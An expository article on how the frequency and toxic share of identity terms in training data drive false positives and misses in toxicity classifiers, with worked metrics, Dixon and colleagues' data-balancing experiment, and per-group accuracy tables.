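# Term frequency in training data and the accuracy of bias and toxicity classifiers on identity terms

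## Identity terms, classifiers that detect biased language, and the errors they make

A bias classifier is a program that labels text as biased, hateful or toxic. One that labels toxicity is usually called a toxicity classifier. Most bias classifiers are language models trained or prompted for the job. Websites run them on readers' comments, and AI companies run them on training data and on chatbot inputs and outputs. They work better on text about some groups of people than others, and much of the difference occurs in text that contains identity terms. These are words and phrases that name a group by a trait such as religion, ethnicity, gender, sexuality or disability. "Gay", "Sikh" and "nonbinary" are examples.

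Classifiers that detect biased language flag some harmless sentences and miss some abusive ones. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reported that early classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments gave the harmless sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. A classifier may also miss a post that abuses Muslims with a coined slur because the word wasn't in its training data. One such slur is "muzrats", which *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) lists among terms from extremist platforms. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) cites a 2018 comparison of several models in which rare and unknown words appeared in 30% of the missed toxic texts from Wikipedia and 43% of those from Twitter. Such words may have caused some of the misses, but the percentages don't prove it. Tweets contain many odd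 spellings, so the fair comparison would be with the toxic tweets that the models caught.

### From text to score to label

A classifier gives a text a score, usually between 0 and 1, or several scores for categories such as insult and threat. The operator sets a threshold, and the software flags every text that scores above it. The operator also decides what happens to flagged texts. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, lists deletion, age barriers, temporary holds, warning labels and exclusion from recommendations as possible actions. Some sites send only the texts near the threshold to a human moderator.

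The choice of threshold matters a good deal. Many researchers simply use 0.5. In *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) searched for the best threshold for Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, and chose 0.20 for their data. The developers of the language model Apertus cleaned its training data by removing the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language instead of setting a fixed threshold (*Apertus*, 2025). This method always removes some documents, even if all of them are mild.

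Most classifiers learn from training data, texts that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. Current ones usually start from a language model that has already learned from pretraining data, a far larger corpus without such labels. A classifier makes an "error" when its output differs from the human label, and some of those labels are open to dispute. Atil and colleagues put six student annotators through three rounds of training, and the annotators reached an agreement of 0.56 on toxicity, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

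### Counting the errors

Take 1,000 comments, 100 of them toxic according to human raters, and suppose a classifier sorts them like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that the classifier misses, here 30 out of 100, or 30%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Accuracy is the share of all texts that it classifies correctly, here (70 + 855) / 1,000, or 92.5%, but a program that flags nothing would reach 90%. Of the 115 comments that the classifier flagged, 45 (39%) were harmless. This share is higher than the false positive rate because it is a share of the flagged comments, not of all harmless comments.

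All three rates depend on the threshold, but AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) bases several of its measures on AUC because it doesn't depend on a threshold. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose three toxic texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The toxic text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold would separate the two classes perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

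A classifier can have a fairly high AUC and still miss most hateful sentences. ToxiGen is a collection of machine-written sentences about minority groups, many of them hateful without using a slur. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues tested Perspective API on a sample of ToxiGen and measured an AUC of 82.9%, yet the service missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. It usually scored hateful sentences higher than harmless ones, so the threshold was probably just too high for text this veiled.

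Suppose that 20 of the 900 harmless comments in the table contain the word "Sikh", and that the classifier flags 8 of them. The false positive rate is 40% for comments with the term and about 4% (37 of 880) for the other harmless comments. The table alone doesn't show this gap.

"Bias" can mean the hostile or demeaning language about a group that a classifier is built to detect. It can also mean a fault in the classifier that makes it err more often on texts with some identity terms than on texts with others. Dixon and colleagues call this fault "unintended bias". They note that every toxicity classifier also has an intended bias, since its makers want toxic comments to score higher than harmless ones. A classifier can be very good at finding biased language overall and still make errors that are badly uneven across identity terms.

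### What the errors cost

Comment moderation is the best-known use of these classifiers. Perspective API handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, according to an audit by Hartmann and colleagues. A false positive can silence someone who has done nothing wrong, often a member of the group the classifier should protect. The audit cites research in which some disabled people censored themselves or withdrew after platforms wrongly removed their posts. A false negative leaves the people under attack exposed to abuse, and some of them also leave the platform.

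The harm from an error also depends on how the site uses the score. Dixon and colleagues imagine a classifier that gives high scores to any comment containing the word "gay". If a site deletes high-scoring comments, its users will find it hard to discuss topics where the word naturally comes up. Comments containing "gay" might instead appear sooner than others if the site uses the scores to decide which comments moderators review first.

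Filtering of training data is much less visible. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets. The makers of Qwen, Gemma and OLMo, among others, used toxicity classifiers to clean their pretraining data. Some teams relied on lists of banned words, and the reports on ten models mentioned no filter for harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier also ran several filters on web pages. One common classifier removed 0.9% of the sentences naming Western women and 0.3% of those naming Western men. The people affected have no way to find out or appeal. When a filter misses hateful text, the text stays in the corpus and the next model learns from it.

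Developers also use classifiers called guardrails to check chatbot users' messages and the replies. A false positive can block a harmless question about transgender health, and a miss can let an abusive reply through. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three guardrails on web sentences that at least one data filter had already flagged. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% of the sentences with transgender mentions and 43.6% of those with cisgender mentions. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 38.1% and 21.5%. These are not false positive rates, because some of the sentences are harmful, and the share of harmful ones may differ between the two groups. Human judgements suggest that much of the flagging was needless. In a sample of 500 sentences, annotators would have kept 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. But the annotators were two linguistics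 students, and the sample was deliberately rich in cases where the systems disagreed, so the figure is a poor guide to the rate on ordinary text.

### Term count and toxic share

The term count is the number of texts in a classifier's training data that contain a given identity term. The toxic share is the fraction of those texts labelled toxic. Neither number means much unless the corpus is named, because a term can be common on the web but missing from a set of labelled comments.

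The number of texts about a group and the share of them labelled toxic can vary independently. TRuST, a dataset of 11,498 human-labelled texts built by Atil and colleagues, contains 105 texts about Arabs and 103 about Latinos, but the annotators marked 65% of the texts about Arabs as toxic and 45% of those about Latinos. It has four times as many texts about women (492) as about men (121), with nearly equal toxic shares, 51% and 48%. These figures describe target groups, meaning the groups that the texts are about or attack, and not single terms. One group can have many names, and a text can attack a group without naming it. For example, one ToxiGen sentence ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin.

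The number of texts that contain a term and the share of those texts that are toxic should be kept apart because they point to different problems. If a term occurs mostly in toxic texts, a classifier can learn to treat it as a sign of toxicity, and adding more texts of the same kind will strengthen that association. Google describes such a case in its teaching material for developers. After users complained about Perspective API, a check of the training data showed that most comments with identity terms for race, religion or gender were correctly labeled toxic. The data lacked harmless comments with the same terms.

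When a term appears in only three training texts, its toxic share is a poor guide to how people use the word, because changing one label moves the share by 33 percentage points. With 3,000 texts, one label moves it by 0.03 points. Having too few texts is a different problem from having a skewed toxic share, but "too little data on this term" can describe both. The distinction matters in practice because adding toxic examples would increase the number of texts but push an already high toxic share higher.

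The percentage of texts about a group that are toxic also needs to be compared with the percentage for the whole dataset. Annotators marked 48% of all texts in TRuST as toxic, so 51% for texts about women is unremarkable there. In a collection of ordinary comments where 10% are toxic, 51% would be unusually high.

### A few common terms and a long tail

Some identity terms appear far more often than others in training data. *ROBBIE* (2023) reports the percentage of documents that mention each term on a list of gender and sex terms, averaged over several large pretraining corpora. "Female" appears in 3.51% of documents and "male" in 2.72%, but the third most common term, "feminine", appears in only 0.34%. "Queer", at 0.25%, and "lgbtq", at 0.18%, are still among the ten most common terms on the list.

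There are many less common identity terms beyond these. *I'm sorry to hear that* (2022) lists roughly 600 identity descriptors in American English. *TIDE* (2023) has 1,419 English head terms, with more than 13,000 related forms. People use far more phrases to describe themselves. *Measuring Dimensions of Self-Presentation in Twitter Bios* (2023) covers 22,516 distinct identity phrases that each occurred in at least 100 bios.

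A term can be scarce in the labelled data used to train a classifier even if it appears in many documents in the pretraining corpus. If comments mentioned "lgbtq" as often as web documents do, a set of 10,000 labelled comments would contain about 18 with the term. If one comment in ten were toxic, about two of those 18 would be toxic. At the same rate of mention, a pretraining corpus of a billion documents would contain about 1.8 million with the term.

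### Four ways for a term to be unfamiliar

A rare term has a low but non-zero count in a given corpus. If a term is rare in the labelled data, the classifier has only a handful of examples to learn from, and the labels they happen to have can strongly affect how it classifies text containing the term.

Other terms have no labelled examples but do appear in the underlying language model's pretraining data. "Genderfluid" could easily be missing from a small set of labelled comments and still occur on many thousands of web pages. The classifier then has to generalize from other terms, and the contexts in which the word appears on the web can make its predictions more or less accurate.

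A third group of terms is absent from both corpora. Newly coined slurs and deliberate misspellings start out in this group, and the model has to rely on fragments of the word and the rest of the sentence. New slurs also make fixed word lists go out of date, which *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) notes leads to misses and false alarms. The 600-term list includes some invented words that sound like English but mean nothing, to test how language models handle an unknown descriptor.

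The hardest case to spot is a term that appears in the training data in another sense, because its count looks high enough. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", which long meant ham and then became a British political insult. Extremists use the ordinary name "Abdul" as a slur. According to Yin and Zubiaga, "Google", "Skype" and "banana" have also served as code words for hateful meanings. A classifier can't learn the hateful use of "Google" from harmless texts about search engines, and may well learn from them to treat the word as safe.

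Classifiers also flag harmless language as toxic. Queer slang gives friendly meanings to words that are hostile elsewhere. In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 sentences containing such slang that annotators had judged harmless. One toxicity classifier flagged 7.81% of them and another flagged 31.16%. Veloso and colleagues suspect that, for some terms, the classifiers were responding to the mainstream meaning, which is an insult.

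Double meanings also make counts of identity terms less accurate. Slang terms like "mother" and "read" have everyday senses, and Veloso and colleagues found that most of the nearly 198,000 raw examples they gathered used the everyday sense. *BeanCounter* (2024), which counts identity terms in business filings, leaves out "straight", "white", "Black", "bi" and "pan" because they mostly have other meanings in the filings. *TIDE* keeps such words and marks those that have a meaning unrelated to identity.

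Researchers often call a term out-of-domain when it is absent from the labelled data, or appears there only in another sense or setting. A term is out-of-domain relative to a particular dataset, and its status can change over time. A slur that no corpus contains this year may be common in the next web crawl.

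## How word counts and label balance turn into errors on a term

The best-documented case of training data causing errors on identity terms comes from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. Dixon and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on 127,820 comments from these pages. Raters had marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people want to leave the discussion. The classifier was a convolutional neural network, an older design that slides small filters along a text and responds to short runs of words.

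The team drew up a list of 51 common identity terms by hand and published the frequencies of 13 terms in toxic comments and in all comments. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. To see what a classifier would learn from this, one has to turn the figures around. The classifier needs to know how likely a comment with "gay" is to be toxic, not how likely a toxic comment is to contain "gay". Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

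P(toxic | term) = P(term | toxic) × P(toxic) / P(term)

For "gay" this gives 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, or about 58%, where 0.096 is the proportion of toxic comments in the team's separate test set of 31,866 comments. A term's count is its overall frequency multiplied by 127,820. The last two columns of the table come from these calculations, and the other figures are from Dixon and colleagues.

| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Toxic share (approx.) | Term count (approx.) |
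|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% | 640 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% | 77 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% | 260 |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% | 51 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% | 130 |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 19% | 26 |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% | 890 |
| islam | 0.10% | 0.08% | 12% | 100 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% | 770 |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% | 64 |
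| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% | 130 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% | 38 |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% | 38 |

The published percentages are rounded, which matters a lot for some terms. A published 3% could be anything from 2.5% to 3.5%, so the share of comments containing "gay" that are labeled toxic could be anything from about 48% to 68%. For "bisexual", 0.01% of roughly 12,000 toxic comments can only be one comment.

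Exact counts exist for a few terms. In *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) counted terms in all 159,686 comments that Dixon's team released, the combined training and test sets. They found that 57.4% of comments with "gay" were toxic, 34.4% of those with "homosexual" and 13.1% of those with "black", so the calculated shares are off by less than four points. The overall toxicity rate was 9.6%, the same as the test-set rate used in the calculation. The term counts agree less well. Zhang and colleagues found 202 comments with "homosexual", while Dixon's percentage implies about 320 in the full set. Perhaps the two teams had different rules for matching words.

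Other collections are skewed in the same direction. In the identity-labeled part of Civil Comments, a large set of comments from news sites, 61% of toxic comments mention an identity, compared with 40% of harmless ones (Schäfer, Heid and Klinger, 2024, *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*).

A similar skew appears in what classifiers flag. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) ran Perspective API on text from a language model and found "gay" in 4.1% of the flagged passages but 0.7% of all passages. The flagged passages might really have been toxic, so the difference alone doesn't prove error. One of the researchers read 50 of them and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. These percentages are rough because they come from one person's reading of 50 passages.

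### A simple model of count and toxic share

Suppose a classifier had to score a comment from a single word in it. The obvious score is the word's toxic share in the training data, but this works badly for rare words. A word seen once, in a toxic comment, would get a score of 1. Statisticians deal with this by pulling the estimate towards the average for all texts:

score = (k + m·p0) / (n + m)

Here n is the number of training texts that contain the word, k is the number of those that are toxic, and p0 is the toxic share of the whole dataset. The constant m sets the strength of the pull toward p0, as if the classifier had first seen m extra texts with the word, a share p0 of them toxic.

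With p0 = 0.1 and m = 20, a slur that appears in 4 training texts, all toxic, gets a score of (4 + 2) / (4 + 20) = 0.25. An identity term that appears in 400 texts, of which 240 (60%) are toxic, gets (240 + 2) / (400 + 20) = 0.58. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier misses the slur and flags the identity term, even in the harmless comments that make up 40% of its uses. The slur is a far better sign of toxicity, but it appears in too few training texts for its score to reach the threshold.

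The formula can also be written so that count and toxic share appear separately:

score = p0 + (p − p0) × n / (n + m)

The word's toxic share is now p, and its skew, p − p0, is how far that share lies above or below the average. The fraction n / (n + m) grows from 0 towards 1 as examples accumulate. The score moves by the skew times this fraction, so a word moves it far only if it has both a large skew and a reasonable number of examples. The slur's skew of 0.9 times 4/24 adds 0.15 to the base rate, while the identity term's skew of 0.5 times 400/420 adds 0.48.

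More examples therefore help with some terms and hurt with others. An always-toxic slur crosses the 0.5 threshold once it has more than 16 examples, and the classifier then catches it. A term with a toxic share of 60% crosses at 80 examples, after which the classifier also flags its harmless uses. A term with a toxic share of 40% never crosses the threshold, however common it is.

The value of m in this example is arbitrary, and the result for the slur depends on it. With m = 5 the slur would score exactly 0.5. A neural network has no m, but training methods such as stopping early or penalising large weights have a similar effect.

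### How certain the link between a word and a label is

A rare term can have a high toxic share by luck. A standard statistic measures how surprising a skew would be if the word had no link to the label at all. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, applied it to words in language datasets:

z = (p − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

The numerator is the skew, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation in the toxic share of n texts, which shrinks as n grows. Suppose a word has a toxic share of 0.2 where the average is 0.1. With 10 examples, z is 0.1 / 0.095, or about 1.05. This is weak evidence, because a word with no link to toxicity would appear in two or more toxic texts out of ten about 26% of the time. With 1,000 examples, a hundred times as many, the same skew gives a z ten times as large (0.1 / 0.0095, or about 10.5), which is practically impossible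 by chance.

In Dixon's data, "muslim" and "transgender" both have a toxic share of about 19%, but "muslim" appears in roughly five times as many comments, so its z is about 3.7, compared with about 1.7 for "transgender". The z for "gay" is about 41.

Gardner and colleagues set p0 to 0.5 for tasks with two labels and to one third for tasks with three. These values suit datasets with equal numbers of each label, but they would be wrong for a dataset where a tenth of the comments are toxic. *CKBP v2* (2023), a paper on a commonsense knowledge dataset, instead set p0 to the label's share of the whole dataset, as the calculations above do. It also left out words that occurred fewer than 20 times, a cutoff that would exclude many identity terms in a small set of comments.

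A word can have a high z even when its effect is small. A word with a toxic share of 0.11 in 100,000 texts has the same z, 10.5, as one with a share of 0.2 in 1,000 texts, but its smoothed estimate would be only 0.11. Slight skews in very common words do still seem to affect trained models. Gardner and colleagues gave two language models single words as input and, among words that appeared at least 20 times, compared the 50 with the highest z for each label with the 50 lowest. On SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs, the model gave the label between 7.9 and 14.7 percentage points more probability for the high-z words, which included "for" and "to". On RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2.2 points. This fits the idea that a skew needs enough examples to affect a model, but the two datasets were also tested with different models. Gardner and colleagues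 also acknowledge that a single word is an unusual input for a model to classify.

Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove a skew. Gardner and colleagues show this with a model of biased collection. Suppose half of all texts containing a word have a given label, but the people collecting the texts reject half of the ones that lack that label. Among the collected texts with the word, the label's share rises from 50% to 67%. Collecting ten times as many texts would still give 67%, with less random variation.

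The statistic can't distinguish a false association from a true one. Gardner and colleagues argue that in language understanding no single word should carry any information about the label, because its meaning always depends on context. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) disputes this as a general rule. In a restaurant or film review, changing the subject usually doesn't change the verdict, but changing the adjective often reverses it, so the two kinds of word can reasonably have different links to the label. The objection seems right for toxicity. A slur ought to raise the score and "gay" ought not to, but both can have a high z, so someone has to decide which links are faults.

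### Where neural networks depart from the simple model

For very simple networks, theory gives almost the same formula. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks, whose output is just a weighted sum of the inputs, on data that fall into clusters. Let π be a cluster's share of the training examples, a the distance of its centre from the origin, and s the average spread of examples within the clusters. If the centres lie at right angles to one another, the trained network's output for a typical example of the cluster is

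π / (π + s/a²)

where 1 would be a perfect answer. This has the same shape as n / (n + m), with the cluster's share in place of the count and s/a² in place of m. The network answers confidently for a large cluster and stays close to zero for a small one. Larger clusters also make their features quicker to learn, so cutting training short hurts small clusters most.

When the spread is close to zero, the cluster's share stops mattering. Lim and colleagues also found this in a small nonlinear network, whose decision boundary shifted with the sizes of four clusters when the clusters were wide but not when they were tight. If text behaves the same way, a network could learn an unmistakable slur from very few examples, and the smoothed estimate would be too pessimistic about it. Applying the result to words is a guess, because their experiments used images and artificial points.

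Other networks give some features more weight than the statistics justify. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network learns it. Networks with one nonlinear hidden layer could rely more on an easy feature than on a more predictive one, which did not happen in linear networks. The smoothed estimate doesn't account for how easily a feature is learned. A single word like "gay" is presumably easier to learn than the fact that a commenter is quoting an insult to object to it. If so, a network would rely on the word even more than its toxic share suggests.

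A network also processes words in combination, so in principle it can learn that "gay" is harmless in "a gay couple" but an insult when directed at another editor. Dixon and colleagues say their network could use context, but that training with too few examples did not force it to.

The counts in a labelled dataset may not explain the errors of newer classifiers at all. Perspective API stopped accepting new users in February 2026 and closes at the end of the year, and researchers are turning to prompted language models instead. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested several of these models on 1.25 million news comments. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the harmless comments that didn't contain "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but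 not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". "You" isn't an identity term, and it's one of the most common words in English, so a lack of examples can't be the reason.

### The puzzle of "bisexual"

Dixon and colleagues also measured each term's false positive rate with a template test, which places the terms in fixed sentences such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]". Their chart of the rates covers 50 terms, apparently from highest to lowest. The table below compares the positions of ten terms in the chart with their smoothed estimates from the training data (p0 = 0.1 and m = 20, as before).

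| Term | Term count | Toxic share | Smoothed estimate | Position in the chart (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| queer | 77 | 48% | 0.40 | 1 |
| bisexual | 38 | 3% | 0.06 | 2 |
| transgender | 26 | 19% | 0.15 | 3 |
| lesbian | 51 | 24% | 0.20 | 4 |
| gay | 640 | 58% | 0.56 | 5 |
| homosexual | 260 | 38% | 0.36 | 6 |
| black | 770 | 11% | 0.11 | 14 |
| heterosexual | 38 | 6% | 0.08 | 22 |
| muslim | 130 | 19% | 0.18 | 29 |
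| white | 890 | 12% | 0.12 | 34 |

The model does well on "gay", "queer", "homosexual" and "lesbian", which have the highest estimates and are all among the first six terms in the chart. It fails badly on "bisexual", which has the lowest estimate of the ten and apparently the second-highest false positive rate. "Heterosexual" has about the same count as "bisexual" and a similarly low toxic share, but comes 22nd. "Transgender" and "muslim" have the same toxic share, and "muslim" has more examples, yet "transgender" is 26 places higher.

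A likely explanation is that errors spread between similar words. The smoothed estimate treats each word separately, but a neural network represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers) and responds similarly to similar vectors. Zhang and colleagues reran Dixon's code with GloVe vectors, which come from a large unlabelled corpus and are close together for words that appear in similar contexts. "Bisexual" appears in similar contexts to "gay", "lesbian" and "queer". In Lim and colleagues' formula, "gay" and "bisexual" are therefore not at right angles, and a filter that learns to react to "gay" in hundreds of toxic comments will react to "bisexual" as well. The 38 comments containing "bisexual", nearly all harmless, may be too few to teach the network an exception.

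Training can also move a word's vector closer to those of insults and swear words. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019) looked up the nearest neighbours of "gay" and "homosexual" in a trained toxicity classifier and found mostly swear words. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023), Chew, Lin and colleagues filtered a set of news comments so that every comment containing "people" was toxic, then trained the language model RoBERTa on it. The neighbours of "people" included "women", "things" and "citizens" before training, and "idiots", "stupidity" and several swear words afterwards.

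Chew and colleagues measured the shift by having a second classifier, trained on unfiltered comments, score the 100 nearest neighbours from before and after training. The scores of the two sets differed by about 29 percentage points on average, compared with about 3 when the training used unfiltered comments, so the skewed labels account for most of the change. They tested an extreme skew, with a toxic share of 100%, but report that their main findings also hold for weaker skews.

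These two studies show that a word with a skewed toxic share can end up among insults. The explanation for "bisexual" also requires that a word without such a skew can acquire the errors of its neighbours. The chart only partly fits this. "Lgbtq", "nonbinary" and "trans" are close in meaning to "gay" but rank near the middle, at 25, 23 and 27. "Trans" has other uses, which might explain its rank, and the other two may have been too new or rare to have good vectors. "Sikh" ranks seventh, with no obvious neighbour to explain its errors. The GloVe vector for "bisexual" may also already have carried an association with sexual or abusive text from the web. A cleaner test would be to remove the comments containing "gay" and "queer", retrain the network, and see whether the errors on "bisexual" fall.

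### Balancing the data as a test of cause

Terms with a high toxic share tend to have high false positive rates, but the evidence so far is correlational. Dixon and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they added 4,620 harmless texts containing the most skewed terms, enlarging the training data by only 3.6%. For each term, they added enough texts to bring its toxic share down to the average. Based on the rounded figures, "gay" alone would have needed around 3,000. They balanced short and long comments separately because toxic comments tend to be shorter and the network was sensitive to length.

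The added texts came from Wikipedia articles, and the team assumed they were harmless. To check, they had 1,000 of the texts labelled, and 99.5% were harmless. The team also trained a control model with 4,620 random texts from Wikipedia articles instead. Without this control, they could not have ruled out that an improvement came from the extra data or the calm style of an encyclopedia. They trained each of the three versions (baseline, control and balanced) ten times because a network's results vary between training runs.

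Their main measure was the false positive equality difference, which adds up how far each term's false positive rate lies from the overall rate:

Σ |FPR − FPR_t|

FPR is the false positive rate on the whole template test, and FPR_t is the rate on sentences with term t. If three terms have rates of 30%, 10% and 5% and the overall rate is 15%, the differences are 0.15, 0.05 and 0.10, and the false positive equality difference is their sum, 0.30. It would be 0 if every term had the same rate. The false negative equality difference is calculated the same way from false negative rates. Both measures depend on the classification threshold, and the team set each model's threshold so that its false positive and false negative rates were equal on ordinary comments.

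| Model | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference | AUC on ordinary comments | AUC on the template test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| Random control | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.957 | 0.946 |
| Balanced | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.959 | 0.960 |

The published figures are apparently sums over the ten training runs, since fifty differences of at most 1 can't add up to 74. Zhang and colleagues give Dixon's baseline as 7.413 and the balanced result as 5.294, which fits this reading. Dividing these smaller figures by the 50 terms gives an average distance from the overall rate of about 15 percentage points for the baseline and 11 for the balanced model.

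The random texts didn't help, but the balanced texts cut the unevenness by 29%. They also improved pinned AUC, another of the team's measures of unevenness between terms. The two sets were the same size and came from the same source, so the difference in results must come from the identity terms in them. This is good evidence that the skewed data caused a substantial part of the errors. AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, so that figure alone gave no reason to prefer the balanced model.

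Adding only harmless texts might have made the classifier miss more abuse of the same groups. The false negative equality difference fell by 16%, so the misses did not become more uneven across terms. This measure doesn't show whether misses became more frequent, because an equal rise for every term would leave it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a useless classifier that gives every text the same label scores a perfect 0.

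Most of the unevenness remained after balancing. Encyclopedia articles that mention gay people don't read much like "I am gay", which may have limited what the network could learn from them. If errors spread between similar words, giving every term an average toxic share might not remove the unevenness either.

The added texts in Dixon's experiment both raised the count of each term and lowered its toxic share. Zhang and colleagues changed only the balance. They kept the original comments but weighted each one in training by the overall share of its label divided by that label's share among comments with the same term and of similar length. If length is ignored, a harmless comment with "gay" gets a weight of 0.904/0.426, or about 2.1, and a toxic one gets 0.096/0.574, or about 0.17. The false positive equality difference fell to 4.798, compared with 5.294 for Dixon's added texts, and the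 false negative equality difference fell from 3.673 to 2.491. Zhang and colleagues took the baseline from Dixon's paper and didn't rerun it, so the small advantage over added texts may not be real. But weighting reduced the differences without adding examples, so the toxic share seems to matter a great deal in its own right.

Both methods worked much better on Civil Comments. With a different type of network, Zhang and colleagues reduced the false positive equality difference from 3.088 to 0.180 by adding 15,249 texts and to 0.085 by weighting. The changes in false negatives were too small to rule out chance.

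Hiding identity terms from the classifier, a seemingly simpler fix, can make it much less accurate. Schäfer and colleagues tested a method that masks the words most closely tied to each identity, 751 in all. For Muslims these included "mosque" but also "world" and "Europe". The classifier's F1 score for toxic comments fell from 0.64 to 0.55. Both misses and false alarms lower this score, which has a maximum of 1.

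More recent work suggests that weighting can fail when it relies on very few comments. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained the small language model DistilBERT on 160,000 news comments. Surana weighted the comments to give each combination of identity and label the same total influence, but capped each comment's weight at 50. The model became better at ranking toxic comments without identity mentions above harmless comments about each of eight groups. For comments about gay and lesbian people, the chance of ranking such a pair correctly rose from 0.80 to 0.92.

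At a threshold of 0.5, however, weighting had mixed results. The error rate on comments about gay and lesbian people had been 16.5 percentage points higher than on comments that mention no identity, and weighting reduced that gap to 12.6 points. For comments about Black people, the gap grew from 16.7 to 22.8 points. The weighted model also scored 4.3% of harmless comments about gay and lesbian people above 0.99, while the unweighted model scored none that high. A likely reason is that a large weight makes a handful of comments count like hundreds without adding the variety of hundreds of real comments.

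## Whether groups with more training examples get better accuracy

Datasets for training bias classifiers contain far more examples about some groups than others. In HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, the three most common target groups account for 44.4% of the labelled posts and the ten least common for only 2.7%, according to *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Adding examples about a group usually improves accuracy on that group, but classifiers are often no more accurate on groups with more examples than on groups with fewer.

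### Fifteen target groups in one dataset

*Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors* (2021) reports training counts alongside accuracy, which is unusual. Shah, Wang and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model from Google, on the hate speech dataset from *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), and scored it separately on each of 15 target groups. Word overlap in the table is the share of a group's most frequent words that are also among the most frequent in the rest of the data.

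| Target group | Training texts | Accuracy | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,652 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Black people | 1,580 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Jewish people | 891 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Muslims | 779 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Transgender people | 640 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Gay people | 580 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Immigrants | 545 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Refugees | 376 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Disabled people | 374 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
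| South Asians | 274 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Arabs | 262 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Gay men | 217 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Black women | 144 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| East Asians | 144 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Hispanic people | 57 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

The classifier did worst on Black women and gay men, who have few training texts. But it did best on South Asians, who have only 274 texts, and was mediocre on women, who have six times as many. It was also far more accurate on East Asians than on Black women, though the two groups have the same number of texts.

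Shah and colleagues conclude that the amount of training data matters but isn't the only factor. They don't give a correlation, but one can calculate it from their table. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the groups on two measures. It is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of groups, and d is the difference between a group's rank by count and its rank by accuracy. Women rank first by count and tenth by accuracy, so d is 9 and they contribute 81 to the sum of squared differences, which is 357. The correlation is 1 − 2,142/3,360, or about 0.36. With 15 unrelated pairs of numbers, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about 19% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.7, so the table is compatible with no relationship or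 a fairly strong one. Without Black women and gay men, the correlation drops to 0.08.

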